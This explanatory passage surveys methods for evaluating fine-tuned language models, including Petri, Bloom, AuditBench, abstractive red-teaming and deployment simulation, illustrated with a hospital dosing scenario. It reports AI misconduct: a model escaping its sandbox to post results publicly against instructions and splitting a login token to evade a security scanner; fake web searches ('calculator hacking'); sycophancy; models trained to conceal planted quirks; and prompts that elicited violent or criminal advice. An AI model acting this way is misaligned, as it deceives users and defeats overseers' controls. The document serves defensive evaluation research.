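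A developer without access to activations or token scores can compare the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, grouped similar differences and turned each group into a hypothesis, which the researchers checked on 500 new prompts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the method detected the harmful advice. It also found that the average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68, a side effect that a test of financial advice would probably not measure.

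The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. That assumption didn't appear in any answer to the 1,000 prompts, so no comparison of those answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues note that their measures assess only the differences the method reports and can't show how many it misses.

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to compare two models, but some of the differences they show may not come from fine-tuning. The reviews *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explain that the way an autoencoder's dictionary of features is trained can create apparent differences between models, and that the fine-tuning data can activate features unrelated to what the model learned. One remedy is to adapt the dictionary in stages, changing the text and the model separately, to see which change produces a new feature.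 It is also hard to say which comparison method works best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers scored one leading method on whether it flags individual inputs and another on how well an agent describes the whole model, so their results can't be compared.

### How many separate things the scores measure

Five benchmarks provide less evidence than they seem to if their scores always rise and fall together. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, a single-author preprint, measures this redundancy with effective dimension. For *k* benchmarks, the calculation starts with the correlation between every pair of benchmarks across many models:

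effective dimension = *k*² / (sum of all the squared correlations)

The sum counts each pair twice, and each benchmark's correlation of 1 with itself once. Three unrelated benchmarks give 9/3 = 3, and three that always agree give 9/9 = 1. Suppose the hospital's exam questions and case notes have a correlation of 0.9, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with its patient conversations. The squared correlations add up to 4.98, so the three tests have an effective dimension of 9/4.98, or about 1.8.

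Wang calculated this for three public leaderboards, both for all the models and for the half with the highest average scores.

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | All models | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| The same, with six older benchmarks | 12 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

General ability dominates a comparison of all the models because strong models beat weak ones on almost everything. Differences between particular skills are easier to see among models of similar strength. The figure for LiveBench's top half is based on only 19 models. A more varied set of 31 benchmarks had an effective dimension of 7.1. Wang reports that Sha and Zhao independently found low effective dimension in such suites.

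Wang then argues that low effective dimension leaves a large blind spot. Wang represents a model's abilities as a solid shape in a many-dimensional space, and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. Different shapes can have the same width in every measured direction, so different models can have the same scores. Adding questions to the same benchmarks only measures the same widths again. Adding new benchmarks helps, but slowly. If the effective dimension is *d*, halving the largest possible hidden difference takes 2^(*d* − 1) times as many benchmarks, or 16 times as many when *d* is 5. This applies only to differences in directions that the benchmarks partly capture. The scores don't measure abilities that no benchmark tests.

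The argument assumes that the shapes are convex (without dents) and that scores rise roughly in proportion to ability. Wang checked the second assumption and found that it held less well among the top models. The result is also a worst-case bound, and its numerical form is too loose to be useful. Wang concludes that scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard can't distinguish models less than 21.2 units apart. But no model there is more than 5.05 units from the average, so no two can be more than 10.1 units apart, and by this bound the scores couldn't distinguish even the best model from the worst. One of the inputs, an angle of 2.10 radians, is also larger than the preprint's own formula allows.

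A simpler experiment in the preprint is more informative. Wang randomly split 12 benchmarks into two sets of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the two sets had different best models. Chance explains some of this, because the top models' scores are very close, but a developer who picks the best model on a handful of benchmarks should expect a different model to be best on others.

Using effective dimension to decide which tests to drop is risky. Wang calculates that seven of the 12 benchmarks give 90% of the full set's coverage, but "coverage" here means patterns in the scores, not the share of a domain. Those patterns come from comparing different models, and scores that usually move together can move apart after fine-tuning. Google's MedGemma 1.5, for example, improved on MedQA and got worse on PubMedQA. A developer who has already trained dozens of versions of a model could instead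 calculate correlations between the *changes* in their scores, which would show which tests are redundant for that kind of training. Even then, a high effective dimension would show only that the tests differ from one another, and the hospital's three tests could be completely uncorrelated without including any questions about chest pain.

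## Searching for failures that no test contains

A developer can have a language model write new test questions. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier found tens of thousands of harmful replies. The researchers did not promise that this would find every critical oversight. Newer tools hold whole conversations and adapt to the replies, but someone still has to tell them what to look for.

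### An audit with Petri

The behavioural audits of the August 2026 fine-tuning methods used a tool called Petri, which starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario and what to try. The hospital might write: "Play a hurried ward doctor who asks for a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. Leave out the kidney results. If the model asks for them, say there is no time."

In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an auditor model then reads the seed, writes the background instructions for the model under test and plays the doctor. It also invents any tools the scenario needs, such as a search of patient records, and makes up their results. If the tested model refuses a request, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, or supply the first words of the tested model's reply. A judge model then copies out the important passages and scores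 the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The hospital would have to add a dimension for unsafe doses.

Many seeds are not designed to draw out a particular behaviour, so the average scores are not failure rates. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models on the same seeds is more informative.

The scenarios depend on what the people writing the seeds think of. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations on one that a person had written. If nobody at the hospital thinks of pregnancy, a hundred variations on the hurried doctor scenario may never include a pregnant patient. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a later version of the tool, comes with more than 170 seeds, but it is designed to look for problems such as reward hacking, so testing for dosing errors would require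 separate seeds.

The auditor also doesn't write like a person. Its messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often as human chat messages did, and contained 5.8 times as many questions. A model could use such clues to recognise the test, and an audit full of long, inquisitive messages gives little evidence of how the model responds to a doctor's six-word message.

### Building a set of tests with Bloom

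Petri explores many behaviours, while Bloom measures how often one behaviour appears. The developer writes a description of it, such as "gives way on a dose when a senior doctor insists", and can add example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages, as Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain:

1. A model studies the description and works out how the behaviour might show itself.
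2. It writes detailed scenarios meant to draw the behaviour out.
3. A model plays the user and any tools in each scenario, in one or more turns.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a second judge reports on the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to show ten odd behaviours and compared each with an uninstructed model, using 50 conversations per test. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the uninstructed one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed about as often as the instructed one.

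The description leaves out many details, and different models fill them in differently. When Gupta and colleagues asked for questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more that leaned towards the Democrats than any other model did. Scores also depend on which model plays the user. One planted behaviour was to grow more cheerful as a conversation went on. The model with this behaviour scored only about one point above the ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points above it when other models did. A low Bloom score may therefore mean that the model playing the user was bad at drawing out the behaviour.

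A large Bloom set can also contain few distinct scenarios. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a set of 50 conversations has ten scenarios, each in five versions, so the hospital should calculate its margin of error using a sample size of ten, not 50.

Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is less suitable when the judge has to decide whether an answer is objectively correct. The hospital could use Bloom to measure how often its model gives way to a senior doctor, but it would need a pharmacist or an answer key to check the doses. Bloom also tests only for the behaviour in the description, so a model that never gives way but has started to invent references would pass.

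### Searching over kinds of request

Suppose one in every 1,000 questions from the hospital's doctors belongs to a category in which the model fails 40% of the time. At 100,000 questions a year, that makes 40 failures. A random sample of 1,000 questions would have a 67% chance of containing no such failure. But if someone could identify the category, 16 questions from it would produce about six failures.

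Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for such categories. They describe each in plain language, for example "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Other automated methods search for individual prompts that make a model fail, but these prompts tend to be so finely tuned that no real user would type them.

To keep the requests realistic, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million user messages from public datasets and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes of each. They used this data to train one small model that proposes categories and another that writes requests in a given category. The model under test answers the requests, and a reward model scores how badly each answer violates a given principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." A category's score is the average over 16 requests.

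They tried two ways of searching:

- **Query-category iteration** keeps the five requests that have produced the worst answers so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes what the five have in common, and the search tries new requests that share some or all of those attributes, along with some from random categories. It keeps the worst five again and repeats.
- **Category-level reinforcement learning** trains the model that proposes categories, rewarding it when a category leads to bad answers. The model that writes the requests doesn't change, so it has no incentive to produce strange wording.

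For comparison, a third search drew categories at random, roughly as often as they occur in the public data. Each search could send up to 102,400 requests to the model under test. The table shows the score of the worst category each search found for GPT-4.1 Mini, averaged over three runs. Higher scores mean worse behaviour.

| Principle violated | Random search | Query-category iteration | Reinforcement learning |
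|---|---|---|---|
| Do not advocate AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Do not support illegal behaviour | −1.63 | 2.13 | 2.40 |
| Do not discriminate by religion | −1.71 | 2.82 | 2.57 |

Both targeted searches also beat random search on these principles for three open models. Reinforcement learning scored higher in seven of the 12 combinations of model and principle, but query-category iteration needed fewer requests to find bad categories, so it is the better choice for a developer with a small budget.

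The scores have no natural unit, so we can't tell from them how often GPT-4.1 Mini broke a principle. The same reward model guided the searches and graded the results, so its mistakes may have inflated the scores.

A larger problem is that these searches could score highly with requests that openly ask for bad behaviour. Rahn and colleagues say many of the violations looked like attempted jailbreaks. To find failures on innocent requests, they added a filter that gives the lowest score to any request that is too explicit. The filtered search found that GPT-4.1 Mini, when asked for a list of prison survival items, often recommended improvised blades and lockpicks. Claude Opus 4.1, asked for ten "grey market" car businesses, which should mean unofficial but legal ones, suggested staging accidents for the insurance money. These are the most useful findings in the study, but Rahn and colleagues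 present them as examples and did not measure how much better than random the filtered search was.

The categories can also show which combination of attributes causes a failure. Rahn and colleagues report in their web summary that requests for a timeline of future technology were far more likely to produce predictions of AI rule if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. At the hospital, staff might find that the model gives bad doses when a question concerns a drug cleared by the kidneys, states the patient's age and asks for a one-line answer. If the model still fails when the question doesn't ask for a short answer, but stops failing when the question omits the age, staff have good reason to suspect that the model is basing the dose on age.

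For this, the hospital would need its own reward model and a collection of doctors' questions, because public chat data contains few of them. The published method also uses only the first message of each conversation, so it can't find a failure that appears after the doctor has objected twice. It searches only for violations of written principles.

### Audits with a known answer

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the audit may be weak. Researchers can test the audit by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with planted faults, all built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, or quirks, such as deferring to users who are wrong or inventing citations about AI safety.

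Sheshadri and colleagues planted each quirk in two ways. They trained one group of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the quirk, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another group on 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with the quirk. Many of the models admitted to the quirk when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training used only examples of good concealment. The stronger version also penalised confessions, and reduced the confession rate to about 1% for models trained on conversations and 2% for those trained on documents.

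The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model it was auditing, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made up to ten guesses about the model's quirk, and the audit succeeded if any guess was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each pairing of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Quirk found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
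| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits with the default seeds | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful configurations, a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts and ran them all. The same techniques didn't help when the agent had to do this itself. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it. The variety of prompts evidently mattered more than the technique, which is encouraging for the hospital because it can try many different prompts without access to the model's internals.

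The second technique helped the agent discover that one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic won't see this behavior. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in its training data. The agent followed this clue and found the quirk in 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations.

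Petri's summaries can make a fault harder to find when the seeds don't match it. The default seeds mostly concern sabotage. Agents that read the summaries found deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents without them, but they found the animal-welfare quirk in only 37, compared with 60. Agents with the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as the other agents did, and often used them to pursue ideas taken from Petri.

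The way the researchers planted the quirk affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which was trained on documents and had the milder concealment training. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Text completion with the helper model found 86.6% and 82.6% of the quirks in the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have found only about 31% in the groups trained on conversations. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the results worse.

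Most developers fine-tune on example answers, as the hospital does, so the lower figures are probably the better guide. A real audit would be easier than this one in some ways, because the hospital's model has not been trained to hide its faults and a stronger agent might use the tools better. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted quirks may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident and affect the model more diffusely. The scoring is also generous, because a real auditor who makes ten guesses has nobody to say which one is right.

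### Looking for a behaviour without its trigger

A search may fail because it never hits on the situation that triggers the fault. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, avoid the need to find it. They train a copy of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let the training adjust only a small, randomly chosen share of the weights it would normally adjust. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. The measure is

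recovered behaviour = score after limited training / score after the same training without the limit

In their first experiment, they trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from controls without the fault, but limited training on 5% of the weights distinguished all five from their controls.

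The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code it has not run, but ordinary test prompts did not reveal this. With 5% of the adjustable weights, the recovered behaviour was 0.64 for false claims about running code and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large prompt search had not found in the model.

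The hospital already has a control, the model from before fine-tuning. If staff fear that the new model drops its warnings in some situation they can't identify, they could train copies of both models on examples of missing warnings and see which learns faster. Repeating this with an unrelated behaviour would show whether the fine-tuned model simply learns everything faster. To use this method, staff must already suspect a particular behaviour. Kane and colleagues also selected seven AuditBench models because they showed their quirks clearly. All seven stood out from the original model, but we don't know how well the method would detect subtler quirks. They have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

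### Estimating what is still unseen

After a search, the hospital will want to know how much it missed. Suppose it draws 10,000 conversations independently from one generator of scenarios, and 200 of them end in a failure. Staff sort the 200 failing transcripts by type and find 12 types that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

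share of further failures that will be of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / failures seen

Here that is 12/200, or 6%. Twelve of the transcripts each contain a type of failure found in none of the other 199, so any of those 12 would have revealed a new type if staff had read it last. The chance that the last transcript read would reveal a new type is therefore 12 in 200, and the chance for the next one should be about the same.

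If real questions resemble the generated ones, the hospital's 100,000 questions a year would produce about 2,000 failures, and roughly 120 of them would fall into types nobody has seen. The estimate does not show how many types those 120 failures represent or how dangerous they are.

It is also imprecise. If *n* is the number of failures, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of types seen once and twice, then

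standard error ≈ √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁/*n*) + 2*f*₂) / *n*

With eight types seen twice, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 11%. The estimate also depends on how staff sort the failures. If they treat wrong doses for each drug and age group as separate types instead of one, more types will appear only once, and the estimate will rise although the transcripts are the same. They should therefore define a type before they start counting.

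The estimate assumes independent draws from a single source, and a search that adapts to what it finds breaks this assumption. Suppose an auditor follows up each of the 12 unique failures with five variations, all of which fail in the same way. There are now 260 failures and no unique types, so the estimate falls to zero, even though the auditor has explored nothing new. An auditor told never to repeat itself makes the estimate too high, because almost every failure it finds will be unique even when few types remain.

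Query-category iteration builds new requests from its worst finds, and A3 builds new hypotheses from old ones, so neither can supply the counts. The hospital can use such a search to find failures and set aside part of its budget for conversations generated without using earlier results. The estimate should include only those conversations, each with a freshly drawn scenario. Even then, the 6% covers only failures that the generator can produce and the judge can recognise.

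### When auditor, judge and model share a blind spot

Suppose the hospital uses one family of models to write its training data, conduct its audit and judge the results, and the whole family has learned an out-of-date dose for a heart drug. The training data contains the wrong dose, nothing prompts the auditing model to test it, and the judging model marks it correct, so the audit finds no problem however long it runs.

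When Anthropic released Petri, it looked for signs that judges favor models from their own company. It tested all 25 auditor-judge combinations of five models from three companies on the same 111 seeds. The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, while its ratings of other companies' models were closer to the other judges' ratings. Anthropic calls the evidence of family bias slight, and differences in taste could explain some of it. Still, a developer who compares models from two companies should use judges from more than one company.

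Using several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two judges each miss 20% of the failures, only 4% escape both when their misses are unrelated, but 20% do when they miss the same ones. Adding a second auditor helps in a similar way. GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at getting Claude Sonnet models to behave badly, although Anthropic would not say with confidence that any auditor was best. However, all five auditors worked from the same seeds, so a situation missing from the seeds could easily be missing from all 25 combinations.

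People can catch errors that all the models share if they read transcripts that the judge passed. They tend to read the ones with the worst scores, which exposes false alarms but not the failures that the judge missed. Anthropic recommends reviewing a representative sample by hand. At the hospital, doctors should read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge passed, without seeing its scores. If they find no failures in 100, up to 3% of the transcripts that the judge passes may still be failures, by the rule of three.

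Who reads the transcripts also matters. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts to check Bloom's judge, and their labels had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's scores. They had already refined the judge's instructions by studying its mistakes, so readers who hadn't helped build it would have been a stricter test. For the heart drug, the hospital needs a reader who knows the current guideline, and a pharmacist from another hospital is less likely to share its staff's habits.

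## Checking the tests against real use

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them much too readily. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI recognised the problem over the weekend and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

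According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evaluation sets used before release generally gave good results, including those that tested behaviour. So did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it. No test in the release process measured flattery, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk and some of its researchers were studying related problems.

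The A/B test is the most instructive of these failures because it tried the update on real users, in the right situations. OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also added the thumbs ratings to the reward during training, so the test partly measured something the update had been trained to increase. Real use can supply the situations for a test, but someone still has to decide what counts as a bad answer.

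### What a record of use shows and omits

Suppose the hospital's doctors have used its model for several months. Staff draw 2,000 of the doctors' questions at random and check whether each belongs to a subgoal that the evaluation set tests. If 1,580 do, coverage is 79%, give or take about 1.8 percentage points. A list written by experts or a dictionary of concepts can show that a situation is possible, but only a record of use directly shows how often it occurs.

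This estimate weights questions by frequency, so the hospital still has to judge how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The record also omits several things:

- **Rare cases.** If one question in 50,000 concerns a particular poisoning, a sample of 2,000 has only a 4% chance of including one.
- **People who don't use the model.** The children's ward may get access next year, and some doctors may have stopped asking about chest pain because the old model answered badly.
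- **Reactions to the new model.** Doctors who find that the fine-tuned model is good at doses may ask it harder questions or stop checking its answers.

A record of use can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained after the release of GPT-5.1 that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI examined its verbal habits and found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The company later traced much of this rise to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward tended to favour metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

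During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. Narrow training had changed behaviour outside its domain, as with the emergent misalignment described earlier, though this change was mostly harmless. A developer would have been unlikely to think of testing for goblins in advance.

Counting how often a word appears can reveal a problem only if someone already suspects that word. OpenAI has also had language models search recorded conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, then assess whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. This can find faults that nobody was looking for, but it would probably miss many cases of flattery, because flattered users tend to be pleased.

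### Replaying conversations with a new model

Old conversations show how the old model behaved. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI uses them to forecast the behaviour of a model it has not yet released. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
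2. Have the new model (the candidate) write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions and have an LLM judge grade the answers. The share of answers that show each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

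If the hospital replayed 5,000 recorded openings and found 15 unsafe doses, it would forecast three per 1,000 answers. It could also replay the same openings with the model from before fine-tuning and compare the two models' answers to each question.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dated between August 2025 and March 2026. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file, so it leaves out, for instance, conversations in which a user uploads a contract and asks about it.

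The researchers judged the method by whether the list had missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether the forecast got the direction of each change right, and how close the forecast rate was to the real one.

### What the audit found

The evidence that the method can find unlisted misbehaviour comes from one case. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which the researchers call calculator hacking. They later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour by auditing the answers, so the audit would have revealed the problem before release.

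A replay can therefore reveal a fault that the old model never showed. But the researchers found this fault with hindsight, and it was fairly common, so they call the evidence limited. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any new kind probably occurs in less than about 0.003% of answers, assuming the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

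### Whether the forecasts got the direction right

OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of challenging prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine kinds of forbidden content over three successive releases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall.

| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
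|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation predicted large changes much better than the challenging prompts did, but it was no better on small ones. Three of the six large changes that the challenging prompts missed involved extremism. None of the four models failed on the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, but the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 answers to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Of the ten large changes that didn't involve extremism, the simulation got nine right and the challenging prompts got seven.

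Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers registered their forecasts before seeing the results. Forecasts from the simulation were right about all four, and those from the challenging prompts were right about two. These forecasts were not strictly made before release, because the researchers registered a first set in March 2026, then improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out and registered a second set in April, a day before they looked at the outcomes.

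### How close the rates were

Forecasting a rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts it believes false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
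| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error factor of 1.5 across all releases. If the real rate is 10, a typical forecast is about 15 or 6.7. The median is the same for the 20 rates reported for GPT-5.4. The summary describes the worst errors as roughly ten times larger, and the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

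For GPT-5.4, the nine largest errors were all underestimates. This is the more dangerous direction for anyone deciding whether to release a model.

The study also compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that nothing would change. The simulation was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was no better. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in eight of those. The developer can't know beforehand which categories these will be, so the simulation is mainly useful for warning of large changes. Fine-tuning is meant to produce such changes in its domain, but the study compared whole releases and did not test the method on narrow fine-tuning.

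To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have produced matching rates, but the rates often differed, and these mismatches explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5. Using older conversations mattered less. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated answers through a different system from the one that serves users, and they have since corrected this.

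That is encouraging, but people probably used these four models in similar ways, so old conversations may be a much worse guide to a model with new abilities. For a typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during those weeks. Recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts than a long history.

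Replays also look much less like tests than ordinary evaluations do. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of the items in six groups of ordinary evaluations.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding rare and serious failures still requires targeted searches. The replay also covers only one answer, so it can't show how the user would respond. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

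### When the model uses tools

A chat answer needs only the conversation so far, but a coding agent may call hundreds of tools whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tools' results.

They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. The model simulating the tools had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. If the candidate ran the same command as the old model, the simulator could return the same result. If a command needed only the code, the simulator could run it on the copy.

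To measure realism, the researchers showed another model, the judge, a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, but a better judge might still detect differences.

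Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. Replaying them with a new candidate model is harder, because the original session helps less once the candidate takes a different path. The hospital would face the same difficulty if its model could search patient records. If a candidate looked up kidney results that the old model had ignored, the simulator would have to supply believable ones.

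### What outsiders can do

Researchers outside a company rarely have access to its users' conversations, but they can use public ones. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free use of ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. The resulting dataset, WildChat, has a million conversations and more than 2.5 million turns.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models to forecast how often each would misbehave. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using them to pick which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

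In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked at where the forecasts fail. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Forecast errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents and tools were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 for misalignment as a whole, unless they averaged the two differently. Hiding the model's private reasoning from the judge, as an outsider would have to, raised the average factor only from 3.6 to 4.0.

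Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models had published Petri scores, and the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.973). This is surprising, since Petri tests for grave misconduct in long invented conversations, while WildChat is mostly brief everyday chat. They suggest that everyday behaviour may predict behaviour when more is at stake, or that Petri's overall score may mainly reflect everyday faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse. If the second explanation is right, a good overall Petri score is weaker evidence that a model avoids grave misconduct than the test's scenarios suggest.

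The judge in this comparison was an OpenAI model, which might favour its own company's models. The ranking hardly changed when Sheahan and Carroll used another judge, but that was an OpenAI model too.

Outside evaluators can also work inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Working there may give them evidence that public data can't provide.

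### A model that did not give up

Replaying old conversations is unlikely to show what a new model will do after an hour of work if the old model would have stopped after a minute. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. The company let some employees use it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways the existing tests had not captured.

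In one task, the model was trying to train a small language model in fewer steps. It was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the public project's rules called for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so testing them with the same instructions and sandbox would have found nothing wrong.

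In another task, a security scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together while the program ran. A check that looks at one action at a time may accept each step, so the test has to look at the whole sequence.

OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, although OpenAI gives no figures. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no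 serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

OpenAI says that improving the model's results on the new tests also made it safer in use. But an incident is only one example of a wider fault, and a model can learn to avoid that example while keeping the fault. The blogger Zvi argues in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that using incidents to find the underlying problem can work, but that patching each new symptom leaves the developer "sitting on a time bomb". Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem with training on honeypot-like scenarios.

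The hospital can reduce this risk by turning each incident into two sets of questions, one for training and one for testing. Suppose the model gives a wrong dose after a doctor pastes in a badly formatted table of blood results. Staff could train the model on variations with one group of drugs, and test it on variations that involve other drugs, tables of other measurements, or results written in plain sentences. If the model improves only on the first set, it has learned about those drugs but not how to read tables.

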